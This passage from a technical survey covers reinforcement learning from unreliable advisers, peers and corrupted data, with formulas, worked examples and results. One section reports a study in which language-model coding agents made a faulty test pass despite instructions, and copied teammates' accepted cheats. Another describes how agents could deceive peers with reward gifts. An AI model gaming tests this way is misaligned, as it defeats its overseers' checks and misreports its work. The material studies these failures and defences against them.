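With rewards between 0 and 1 and a planning horizon of *n* steps, the average loss per step is on the order of $n^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, this is 0.1 for 10,000 steps and 0.01 for 100 million. Michael Cohen objected in a comment that the result seems to cover only environments where no mistake is permanent. The objection looks mistaken, because the step he cites drops only states that the learner can't reach from its starting state. A trap that it can enter but not leave stays in the model. A more serious limit, which Kosoy acknowledges, is that the adviser must already know how to avoid every catastrophe.

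### A critic who is wrong in some places

A robot that earns 100 points for finishing a task, and loses one for every step, learns little about which early steps helped. A critic who comments on each step can provide that information. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) gives the example of a teacher who doesn't understand a robot arm's joint limits, and so gives wrong feedback near those limits and correct feedback elsewhere. The paper's method, REPaIR, uses the total reward of each attempt to estimate which feedback is correct.

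For each action *a* in state *s*, the robot remembers $R_{\max}(s,a)$, the highest total of any attempt that included that action. Its trust in praise for the action is

$$t = \frac{R_{\max}(s,a) - \min R_{\max}}{\max R_{\max} - \min R_{\max}}$$

and its trust in criticism is 1 − *t*. The robot keeps feedback with high trust, reverses feedback with very low trust, and ignores the rest. Suppose the remembered totals run from −10 to 90, and the thresholds are 0.85 and 0.05. Criticism of an action from the 90-point attempt has a trust of 0, so the robot treats it as praise. Praise for an action whose best attempt earned 40 has a trust of 0.5, so the robot ignores it.

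The rule rates actions too highly when they waste time but do no lasting harm. In a simulated test, a robot had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, and the best possible total was 94. Taking an object out and putting it back lowers the total to 92. If the lowest remembered total is −20, a critic who rightly objects to this action gets a trust of 1 − 112/114, or about 0.02, and the robot treats the objection as approval.

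Kessler Faulkner and colleagues added REPaIR to three existing methods, each of which has a setting for how much to trust the critic. They used a setting of 0.8 with REPaIR and compared the results with those from ten settings without REPaIR. The table gives the share of those ten that REPaIR significantly beat and the share that significantly beat REPaIR.

| Method | Feedback right in 40% of states | Feedback right in all states |
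|---|---|---|
| TAMER-P | 80% and 0% | 30% and 50% |
| TAMER-W | 100% and 0% | 10% and 60% |
| Policy Shaping | 100% and 0% | 60% and 30% |

REPaIR is therefore useful mainly as a safeguard when the designer doesn't know how good the critic is. The researchers report an advantage over a robot with no critic only when feedback was right in at least 60% of states, or 80% for TAMER-P. They also tested REPaIR on a real robot arm that had to grasp a cup, with a camera system as the critic. The camera couldn't see the cup whenever the gripper blocked its view. The arm did slightly better with REPaIR, but the difference was not significant with five runs per method.

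### Counting how often each expert is right

Love, Ajoodha and Rosman, in *Should I Trust You?*, imagine a care robot that takes advice from a panel of nurses and orderlies. Their method, CLUE, handles one-step decisions, in which an action has no effect on the next situation. If an expert has given *n* pieces of advice and the robot considers *x* of them correct, its estimate of the expert's reliability is

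$$\rho = \frac{x+1}{n+2}$$

A new expert starts at 0.5, and one with eight correct answers out of ten has 0.75. The robot counts advice as correct if it names the action with the robot's highest current reward estimate. These judgments are poor at first and improve as the robot learns.

When experts disagree, the robot combines their advice using Bayes' rule. Assume that experts err independently and that an expert who errs is equally likely to name any of the wrong actions. With *K* actions, the probability that action *a* is best is proportional to the product of one factor per expert, which is $\rho$ (the expert's reliability) if the expert recommended *a* and $(1-\rho)/(K-1)$ if not. For example, if there are eight actions and an expert with a reliability of 0.9 recommends one while an expert with a reliability of 0.5 recommends another, the first action has an 83% chance of being best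 and the second has a 9% chance. Love and colleagues leave out the division by *K* − 1, so in their formula an expert with a reliability of 0.5 has no influence, even though random guessing among eight actions would be right only one time in eight.

The robot identifies the action most likely to be best and takes it with a probability equal to its chance of being best. Otherwise, the robot acts as it would without advice. If the chance is below 25%, it ignores the advice.

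In 100 simulated environments, a robot with one perfect expert learned faster with CLUE than without advice, but more slowly than a robot that always followed the advice. When the one expert was always wrong, the robot that always followed the advice failed, while CLUE did about as well as no advice. CLUE did best with a panel of seven experts whose reliabilities ranged from 0 to 1, and it ranked them correctly. Its reliability estimates were less extreme than the true values, at 0.82 for the expert who was always right and 0.11 for the one who was always wrong.

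All the experts were programs, and each erred at the same rate in every situation. Love and colleagues acknowledge that a saboteur who gave good advice when little was at stake and bad advice when it mattered would still be rated highly reliable.

### Consistency, hindsight and hesitation

Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, estimate trust separately for each state. Their method, LUNAA, computes three scores between 0 and 1 and uses the lowest:

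$$\text{trust}(s,a) = \min(c,\, o,\, b)$$

- *Consistency*, *c*, depends on the share of the last ten pieces of advice in that state that recommended the same action. It is 0 if the share is half or less, and 1 if the advice never varied.
- *Hindsight*, *o*, is REPaIR's formula for trust in praise, applied to the recommended action.
- *Behaviour*, *b*, falls if the person took a long time to answer or their face moved a lot.

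If someone recommended the same action nine times in ten, *c* is 0.8. With *o* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.9, trust is 0.6, and the robot rejects the advice at least 40% of the time. It rejects more advice as training goes on because its confidence in its own policy rises.

In a small simulated grid, a robot received advice that was correct in every square but one. When the bad advice varied, judging it by consistency and hindsight let the robot learn faster than it did with no advice or with a standard method that gradually reduces trust everywhere. When the adviser always made the same mistake, the robot learned no faster this way than with the standard method, and both were slower than no advice. Adding simulated signs of the adviser's hesitation, which were wrong 5% of the time, solved this problem. But if the adviser seemed sure of half the bad advice, the robot again did worse than with no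 advice.

The researchers then asked 28 people to help a robot sort objects into boxes. The correct box depended on weight, which only the robot could measure, but the colours of the objects and boxes suggested sorting by colour. People gave good advice about reaching for and grasping objects, but much worse advice about which box to use. The robot learned faster from this advice with consistency and hindsight than it did with the standard method or with no advice.

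Response time reveals doubt, but not errors that people are unaware of. People who got no feedback took a median of 1.60 seconds to choose a box, which they often got wrong, and 1.81 seconds to give other advice. In a later task, where people knew that weight mattered, they took 2.56 seconds for unfamiliar objects and 1.17 for familiar ones. Facial movement barely differed between sure and unsure advice, and the analysis had to leave out seven bearded participants.

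Advisers can also state how uncertain they are. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) represents an opinion on whether an action is good as belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. The learner converts the opinion into a probability $b + au$, where *a* is the probability it would assume without advice. With four possible moves and *a* = 0.25, an opinion with *b* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.3 becomes 0.675, while a completely uncertain opinion (*u* = 1) becomes 0.25 and has no effect. So that advisers don't have to choose these numbers, the method sets *u* based on the adviser's distance from the place in question. In tests with simulated and human advisers, even uncertain advice improved learning.

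### Reliability as part of the hidden state

An adviser may recommend something odd because they are unreliable, or because they can see something the agent can't. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, handle both possibilities with a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which the agent doesn't see the state directly and keeps a probability for each possible state. They add the adviser's reliability λ to what is hidden. If $Q(s,\sigma)$ is the long-run value of action σ in state *s*, the adviser suggests σ with probability

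$$P(\sigma \mid s,\lambda) \propto e^{\lambda Q(s,\sigma)}$$

With λ = 0, the adviser suggests actions at random. With λ = 1 and three actions worth 5, 4 and 3, it suggests the best one 67% of the time. The agent considers five values of λ, from 0 to 10, and updates its beliefs about the state and λ together.

In a simplified example, suppose an agent is 90% sure its target is to the east and 10% sure it is to the west. It thinks the adviser is equally likely to be good (right 95% of the time) or to be guessing. The adviser suggests west. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the target is to the west rises from 10% to 23%, and the probability that the adviser is good falls from 50% to 22%. If the agent then finds the target to the west, its trust in the adviser recovers.

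Asmar and Kochenderfer tested this on Tag, a simulated chase, with a suggestion at every step. The rewards per chase were as follows:

| Agent | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores suggestions | −10.7 | −10.7 | −10.7 |
| Always obeys | −13.7 | −7.7 | −3.3 |
| Knows λ | −8.0 | −4.9 | −2.8 |
| Infers λ | −8.0 | −5.0 | −2.8 |

Inferring the adviser's reliability worked almost as well as knowing it, partly because the agent already knows the rewards and rules of the game. It can therefore check a suggestion by calculation instead of by trying it.

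In another version, the agent had to spend a step asking for each suggestion. With an adviser who answered at random, an agent that assumed λ = 5 asked about 22 times per chase and scored −15.0. The agent that inferred λ asked about once every three chases and scored −11.3, slightly worse than never asking. In RockSample, a task about collecting valuable rocks, the agent lost a point for each question. The agent that inferred λ never asked, even when the adviser was excellent and an agent that assumed λ = 5 gained 1.6 points by asking. It initially doubted the adviser too much to expect a question to be worth the lost point, so it never received the suggestions that could have corrected those doubts.

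Reliability can also change, for instance when an operator gets tired. An agent that allowed for a 5% chance of a change at every step recovered much faster when the adviser got worse. But it also took only about 33 steps, roughly the length of one chase, to forget what it had learned. Because λ is never negative, the agent can ignore a liar but can't learn to do the opposite of what the liar suggests.

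### Learning among equals

In all these methods, the adviser's skill is fixed or changes for reasons unrelated to the learner. When several beginners advise one another, each one's skill changes as it learns. Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Learning*, give each agent its own copy of the same task. At every step an agent describes its situation, its peers reply with what they would do, and it chooses among their suggestions and its own. It follows peer *j* with probability

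$$\frac{e^{v_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{v_k/\tau}}$$

where $v_j$ is its trust in that peer and τ a temperature. With trusts of 1, 0.5 and 0, it follows the most trusted peer 51% of the time at τ = 1 and 99% of the time at τ = 0.1. The temperature can fall during training, so the agent samples widely at first.

Choosing a peer is a bandit problem in which the levers' payouts drift, so recent results should count for more. After following peer *j*, the agent updates its trust by

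$$v_j \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,v_j + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma Q(s') - Q(s)\big]$$

Here *r* is the reward the agent received, and $Q(s')$ and $Q(s)$ are its estimates of future reward from the new and old states under its own policy. The bracket measures how much better the advice turned out than the agent's own choice would have been. Derstroff and colleagues set α to 0.99, so trust depends almost entirely on the latest result. They combine trust with the agent's own estimate of the suggested action's value and a leaderboard of advisers shared by the whole group.

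The table gives the average reward during training for groups of four. In the first four tasks, simulated bodies learn to move, and the other two tasks are searches for a goal in a square room.

| Task | Alone | Peer learning | Random choice among suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,270 | 9,014 | 9,129 |
| Walker2d | 1,558 | 2,160 | 1,970 |
| Ant | 2,694 | 2,459 | 2,109 |
| Hopper | 2,059 | 2,123 | 2,483 |
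| Room, 21 × 21 | 46 | 72 | 68 |
| Room, 27 × 27 | 32 | 58 | 69 |

The lone agent did better on two of the four movement tasks, and choosing a suggestion at random did about as well as trust. In a separate comparison across all four movement tasks, scaled from 0 to 100, the lone agent scored 59.7, random choice 65.0 and the full trust method 67.1. Most of the benefit therefore came from having peers at all, perhaps because their suggestions led each agent to try more varied actions.

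Trust should matter more when some peers are bad. In one test, a hostile peer always recommended moving away from the goal. The agents got no reward until they reached the goal, so bad advice initially looked no worse than good advice. The group still learned faster than a lone agent. In another test, two learners had an expert and a novice as peers, and neither peer improved. The learners soon avoided the novice and relied on the expert until one learner had overtaken it.

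Neither test included a hostile majority. An agent that relied only on its own rewards should be able to cope with one, given enough time. The shared leaderboard is more vulnerable because a hostile peer could report false results to it.

### Peers who can pay one another

Some designs let agents add to one another's rewards, so that a group can encourage cooperation. Agent *j* then receives

$$r_j = r_j^{\text{env}} + \sum_{i \ne j} g_{ij}$$

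where $r_j^{\text{env}}$ comes from the environment and $g_{ij}$ is a gift from agent *i*. If the learner adds up everything it receives, a peer can change the very signal that the learner uses to test advice.

*Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) describes how an agent might exploit its peers in Harvest, a game in which apples grow back only if enough are left nearby. An agent with unlimited gifts could keep most of the apples by rewarding the others for not exploring. Suppose a learner collects one apple a step, worth one point, and could collect three a step in an orchard it hasn't found. If a peer gives it an extra point for each step it stays put, the learner gives up two points for each step it explores instead of one, so it soon stops exploring. The peer can then stop giving it points, and the learner still won't know about the orchard.

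The simplest protection is to take each gift out of the giver's own reward. Chelărescu reports that groups in earlier experiments with Harvest did best under this rule. Agents could also refuse gifts from peers with a bad reputation, or punish peers who do suspiciously well, though success isn't proof of deception. Testing peers with tempting situations would expose some cheats, but it assumes that a peer's character doesn't change. An expert with other aims can also give a misleading demonstration to an agent that learns by watching. The review contains no experiments of its own, so the Harvest scheme shows what is possible, not what agents have learned to do.

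### Language-model agents that copy cheating

Language models are fairly good at identifying reliable peers. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models picked out the most reliable peer from past interactions more than 90% of the time on one set of exam questions, and frontier models did so more than 85% of the time on a harder set. Too little trust can also be harmful. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures trust by how much agents spend to check their teammates' work. The agent that never came to trust its teammates lost every scenario with adversity, and 99% of its deaths came from penalties for indecision rather than from misplaced trust.

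Recognising a reliable peer doesn't help if the measure of success is wrong. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed because the test's expected answer was wrong. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input. The study used 20,111 agents in 17 experiments, whose designs and predictions were registered in advance. About four fifths of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

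When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it.

Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These agents were in live teams, so some of the gap may reflect problems that were easier to cheat on. In experiments with planted records, which avoid this confound, one accepted cheat raised gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The rate for gpt-4.1 rose from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty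 test in all 84 cases. The ranking of models may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

The experiments suggest that the record encourages cheating both by implying permission and by supplying a method. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat cut copying from 96% to 68%, so approval matters, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway. Rejecting a cheat therefore gives limited protection if other agents can still read it.

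Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the teammate's cheat had no label in the record, and 82% cheated if it had already been labelled as accepted. In teams with one cheater whose cheat was unlabelled, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. A note from an honest agent in the record made almost no difference.

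Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from a single agent, using 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents were always honest, and no code in the record was labelled as accepted. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Seeing honest attempts fail may also have led some agents to cheat, because in a separate test 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when the record was empty.

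The habit did not always carry over to new work. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results show how readily cheating spreads once it appears but not how often it would appear in ordinary use.

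## Several agents learning together from partly corrupted data

Agents that learn together can pool their data as well as advise one another, but errors in the data then spread to the shared result. If ten can-collecting robots each learn in a separate copy of the same office and average what they have learned, one false report affects all ten. If several robots work in one office and each has its own reward, a mistake about one robot's reward also changes what the others should do.

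### Pooling experience of one task

In *federated* reinforcement learning, *N* agents face copies of the same task and send summaries of their experience to a central server, but keep the raw records private. *Q-learning* estimates $Q(s,a)$, the long-run value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. If every agent collects *T* observations and all are honest, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{NT}$, compared with $1/\sqrt{T}$ for an agent on its own. A hundred agents therefore have about one tenth the error of a single agent.

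A single Byzantine agent can destroy this benefit if the server takes a plain average. *Median of means* is more robust. The server divides the reports into buckets, averages each bucket, and takes the median of those averages. Suppose 21 robots each search a floor for cans for an hour. Each search finds six cans a third of the time and none otherwise, so the true average is 2. Two of the robots are Byzantine and report 1,000 cans each.

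| Bucket | Reports | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 6, 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 6, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 6, 6, 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 0, 0, 1,000 | 333 |
| 7 | 6, 0, 1,000 | 335 |

The median of the seven bucket means is 2, which is correct. The average of all 21 reports is 97, and their median is 0 because most searches find nothing. Two Byzantine agents can corrupt at most two buckets, so the method works as long as there are more than twice as many buckets as Byzantine agents and each bucket holds enough reports to average out random variation.

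### Leaving less room for lies

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication*, build median of means into a learning algorithm. On its own, a robust average would leave a permanent error. Honest reports differ by chance, so a Byzantine agent can send something false but plausible. The algorithm therefore makes honest agents agree more closely before they report. Each round has four steps:

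1. The server sends its current table of Q-values to every agent.
2. For each state and action, each agent collects *H* observations and averages the reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state.
3. The server combines the agents' averages by median of means.
4. The server moves its table part of the way towards the result.

Averaging *H* observations reduces the scatter of honest reports by a factor of √*H*, so a false report must also deviate less to remain plausible. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of *NT*, so as *T* grows, almost all the extra data goes into making rounds longer. The damage from Byzantine agents therefore shrinks towards zero.

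If a share ε of the agents are Byzantine, the largest error in the table is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{NT}} + \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

ignoring logarithms and a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-2.5}$, which is 316 when γ = 0.9. A follow-up, Maity and Mitra's *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026), replaces median of means with a trimmed mean, which limits extreme reports before averaging. This reduces the second term to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{T}$.

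With 1,000 agents, 10,000 observations each, and 1% of agents Byzantine, the first bound is 0.0013 and the second is 0.0004, compared with 0.01 for an honest agent working alone. Adding agents reduces only the first term of each bound, so it helps little beyond about 1/ε agents (100 here) under the first bound and 1/ε² (10,000) under the second.

The first theorem requires more than eight buckets per Byzantine agent and at least two agents per bucket, so fewer than one agent in 16 can be Byzantine. Maity and Mitra simulated a grid with ten states and five actions, where each agent made 25,000 observations. By my calculation from their formula, the theorem would require about 1,550 agents for this setup even if only 1% were Byzantine.

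The simulation used 50 to 1,000 agents, a tenth of them Byzantine, and each Byzantine agent added 10,000 to its reports. The estimates still settled close to the true values, so the theorem is probably too conservative.

### The unavoidable cost of corruption

No server can reliably keep its error much below $\varepsilon/\sqrt{T}$. Maity and Mitra prove this by comparing two worlds that look alike, as in the argument about dishonest majorities, although here most agents are honest. Each world has one state and one action, and the average reward differs slightly between them. An honest agent's average over *T* rewards has a standard deviation proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. If the worlds differ by about ε times that amount, the honest averages have almost the same distribution in both. Only a share of about ε would have to change to make the distributions identical, and the Byzantine agents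 can make that change through their own reports. In at least one world, the server's error then exceeds a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{T}$ at least a quarter of the time, even if the server sees every raw reward.

This cost shrinks with more data only because honest agents err at random, unlike evaluators who share a systematic bias.

The follow-up also lets each agent move through the task instead of sampling every state and action on demand. Agents may then cover different parts of the task, so for each state and action, the server combines reports only from agents that can reach it. Honest agents must be a majority within each of these groups. If 10 of 100 robots are Byzantine, but those 10 include three of the five robots that visit the third floor, the server can learn false values for that floor.

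In simulations with 2,000 agents, two Byzantine agents were enough to make a plain average useless. The robust algorithm's error was about 0.01 even with 20 Byzantine agents. Consecutive observations on an agent's path are correlated, so the proof uses only widely spaced ones, but this worked poorly in a test on a task with six states. Following the theory meant keeping one observation in 140, which left 60 of each agent's 8,400 observations. The error was 4.98, compared with 0.02 when agents kept everything.

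In both algorithms, the server assumes a limit on the share of Byzantine agents but keeps no record of each agent's reliability, so it treats an agent that sent an absurd number in one round like any other in the next.

### Voting between separately trained policies

A server can also combine the agents' policy updates instead of their Q-values. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, found that several robust rules for averaging these updates failed when 30% of agents were malicious. On a pole-balancing task, an attack reduced the score under one of these rules from 500 to 101.

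Their defence divides the agents into groups, trains a separate policy in each, and chooses every action by a vote among the policies. If five groups' policies choose the same action, two malicious agents cannot change the result, because each belongs to only one group and can affect only one vote. The defence restored the score to 500.

The guarantee doesn't explain that success, because nine of the 30 agents were malicious and with five groups the theorem covers at most two. The robust rule inside each group must have contributed much of the protection, since the vote did not protect groups that used a plain average. The theorem also shows only that an attack doesn't change the chosen action, not that the action was good.

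### Byzantine agents that act

Unlike a false report, which a server can discard, an action can't be undone once an agent has taken it. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a controller that plans a joint action for a team. A fixed, unknown group of members sees the plan and can secretly replace its own part of it. The controller sees the true reward and the next state, but not who deviated or what they did.

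The controller's aim is to find a policy that does well against the worst such interference. Let $v^*$ be the highest return that any policy can guarantee, $W_k$ the return that the policy in episode *k* guarantees, and $m_k$ its expected return against what the Byzantine agents actually do. The *security regret* over *K* episodes splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(v^*-W_k) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(v^*-m_k) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}(m_k-W_k)$$

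The first part is the *return regret*, which the controller can learn to reduce. The second is the *response gap*, which measures how much worse the Byzantine agents could have made things.

The response gap can stay hidden forever. Suppose two robots carry a cabinet across one of two bridges, and the second robot is Byzantine. One bridge is safe whatever the second robot does, while the other collapses if that robot drops its end. If the robot never drops it, both bridges hold every time, and the controller cannot learn which is safe. Sun and Wang's proof uses two worlds of this kind. The return regret is zero in both, but the expected security regret is *K*/2 or more in at least one.

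For tasks with *H* steps, *S* states and *A* joint actions, Sun and Wang give an algorithm whose return regret is at most of order $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the Byzantine agents always act as harmfully as possible, the response gap is zero and the same bound applies to the security regret, so a controller can learn more about security from agents that always attack than from agents that wait before attacking.

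The result is far from practical. In a problem with ten states, ten steps and two agents with four actions each, the bound with its published constants becomes informative only after about 360 billion episodes. The algorithm also relies on a planning step for which Sun and Wang give no fast method, and the algorithm does not identify the Byzantine members.

### When one agent's reward is wrong

In the second case, the agents have different rewards, which a learner has to infer from preferences. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, by Nika and colleagues, extends the single-agent model of contaminated preferences to a Markov game with *n* agents. Each sample contains two recordings of the whole group and a vector of *n* labels, one for each agent. With two robots, the labels (+1, −1) mean that the first recording was better for robot 1 and the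 second was better for robot 2. As in the single-agent model, an attacker can alter up to a fraction ε of the samples.

Suppose robot 1 wants a floor to itself, while robot 2 prefers the fourth floor whether or not it has company. Their rewards are as follows, with robot 1's first:

| | Robot 2 on the third floor | Robot 2 on the fourth floor |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 on the third floor | 1 and 3 | 5 and 6 |
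| Robot 1 on the fourth floor | 5 and 3 | 1 and 6 |

The right plan is to send robot 1 to the third floor and robot 2 to the fourth. If corrupted labels reverse robot 2's apparent preference, the learner swaps the two floor assignments. Robot 2 can then gain 3 points by moving to the fourth floor. If it does, robot 1's reward falls from 5 to 1, even though the learner had estimated robot 1's reward perfectly.

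The *Nash gap* adds up how much each agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi)\Big]$$

Here $V_i$ is agent *i*'s expected return and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' policies. The swapped plan has a gap of 3. A gap of zero means the plan is a *Nash equilibrium*, which can still be bad for everyone.

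### Why the data must cover deviations

A single learner can learn a good policy from data that cover only the best policy, because it can assume the worst about all the others. In a game, the same data would not show whether the policy is an equilibrium. If the recordings only show robot 1 on the third floor and robot 2 on the fourth, the learner cannot know whether either robot would gain by switching floors.

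It also needs recordings of both robots on the fourth floor, which show what robot 1 gets by moving, and of both on the third, which show what robot 2 gets. It doesn't need recordings of both moving. Data that include an equilibrium and each agent's separate deviations from it have *unilateral coverage*, while data that include every joint action have *uniform coverage*. In a single state with ten agents and four actions each, unilateral coverage requires 31 joint actions and uniform coverage requires 1,048,576. Nika and colleagues describe joint actions by their features, so their data have to cover the relevant combinations of features instead of every joint action.

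### From preferences to a joint policy

With uniform coverage, the algorithm has three stages:

1. It estimates each agent's reward by trimmed likelihood, which ignores the comparisons that fit worst, and keeps a range of plausible rewards around the estimate.
2. Working backwards from the last step of the task, it makes a low estimate of each agent's return under a joint policy and a high estimate of what the agent could get by deviating. A robust form of regression limits the effect of altered recordings.
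3. It picks the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap.

Because the estimates exaggerate the temptation to deviate, the true gap is, with high probability, no larger than the estimated one.

Unilateral coverage leaves some rewards almost unconstrained. The algorithm therefore searches the plausible rewards for a set that makes the gap large, then picks the policy that does best under that set. It searches in the direction of the average difference in features between the first and second recordings in each pair. This choice is questionable because, if the same policies produced both recordings, the average difference is close to zero and the search hardly moves, even if the data have the coverage the theorem requires. The bound may still hold because the algorithm also penalises poorly covered actions.

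Computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, so Nika and colleagues also consider a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared random signal can coordinate the agents and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. For example, a coin toss could determine which of two robots goes through a narrow door first. Agents can approach such an equilibrium by playing each step of the game many times in simulation and giving more weight to actions that would have done well. This condition is weaker than a Nash equilibrium because an agent might still gain by deviating after it learns which action the signal assigns to it.

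| Coverage | Kind of equilibrium | Growth of the gap with ε | Feasible to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nash | Nearly ε | No |
| Unilateral | Nash | √ε | No |
| Unilateral | Coarse correlated | √ε | Yes, in slightly more than polynomial time |

Every bound also multiplies these terms by the number of agents and by factors for task length and coverage quality, and adds a term that shrinks as the data grow. The first bound is best on these terms alone, but the two with √ε can be better on long tasks. For a task of *H* steps, the first bound contains a factor of $e^H$, while the other two contain $H^{5/2}$. At ten steps, these factors are about 22,000 and 316.

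Nika and colleagues leave open whether √ε is the best possible rate under unilateral coverage, and they have not tested the algorithms experimentally. Their method bounds the share of bad samples but does not evaluate the people who supplied them.

### Training a team from comments

In *M3HF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judge feedback by its results. Their agents share a known task reward that is too sparse to learn from easily. Training pauses up to five times so that a person can watch a recording and comment on it. A language model identifies which agent each comment concerns and uses a set of templates to turn the comment into an extra reward. For example, "The red chef should get the onion" becomes a penalty proportional to the red chef's distance from the onion.

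Each agent trains on a weighted sum of the task reward and the rewards from comments. Older comments lose weight over time. After each phase, the newest comment's weight rises by a fixed amount if the agents' performance on the original task reward has improved. Otherwise, it falls by the same amount, but not below zero.

The main tests used a version of the video game Overcooked, in which three cooks with a limited view have to chop vegetables, combine them on a plate and deliver a salad. In a divided kitchen with a three-vegetable recipe, the full method had an average return of 102.7 over three runs. The average was 68.7 without the adjustment for results, 45.3 when the language model did not sort the comments by agent, and 43.1 when people commented only at the start. The method also outperformed the methods it was compared with on most measures in a five-a-side football simulation, including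 the share of matches won.

The evidence on bad comments is more limited. Wang and colleagues simulated a commentator who wrongly said that the cooks had finished the task and had nothing to improve. The team then did slightly worse than one trained without comments. But this comment recommends no action, so the test shows little about comments that recommend something harmful. The researchers also prove that bad comments can lower performance by at most a fixed amount overall if the method measures each change in performance accurately. That amount can be large, because it includes a factor of 200 at the discount rate in the experiments.

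Judging comments by results is also harder with several learners. Suppose one comment sends the red cook to fetch the onion, which helps, and another tells the green cook to wait in the doorway, which gets in the way. If the team's score rises, both comments gain weight. The score might also have risen only because the cooks had trained for longer. The method rates each comment but not the person who made it, so if someone's first four comments all did harm, their fifth still starts with the same weight as anyone else's.
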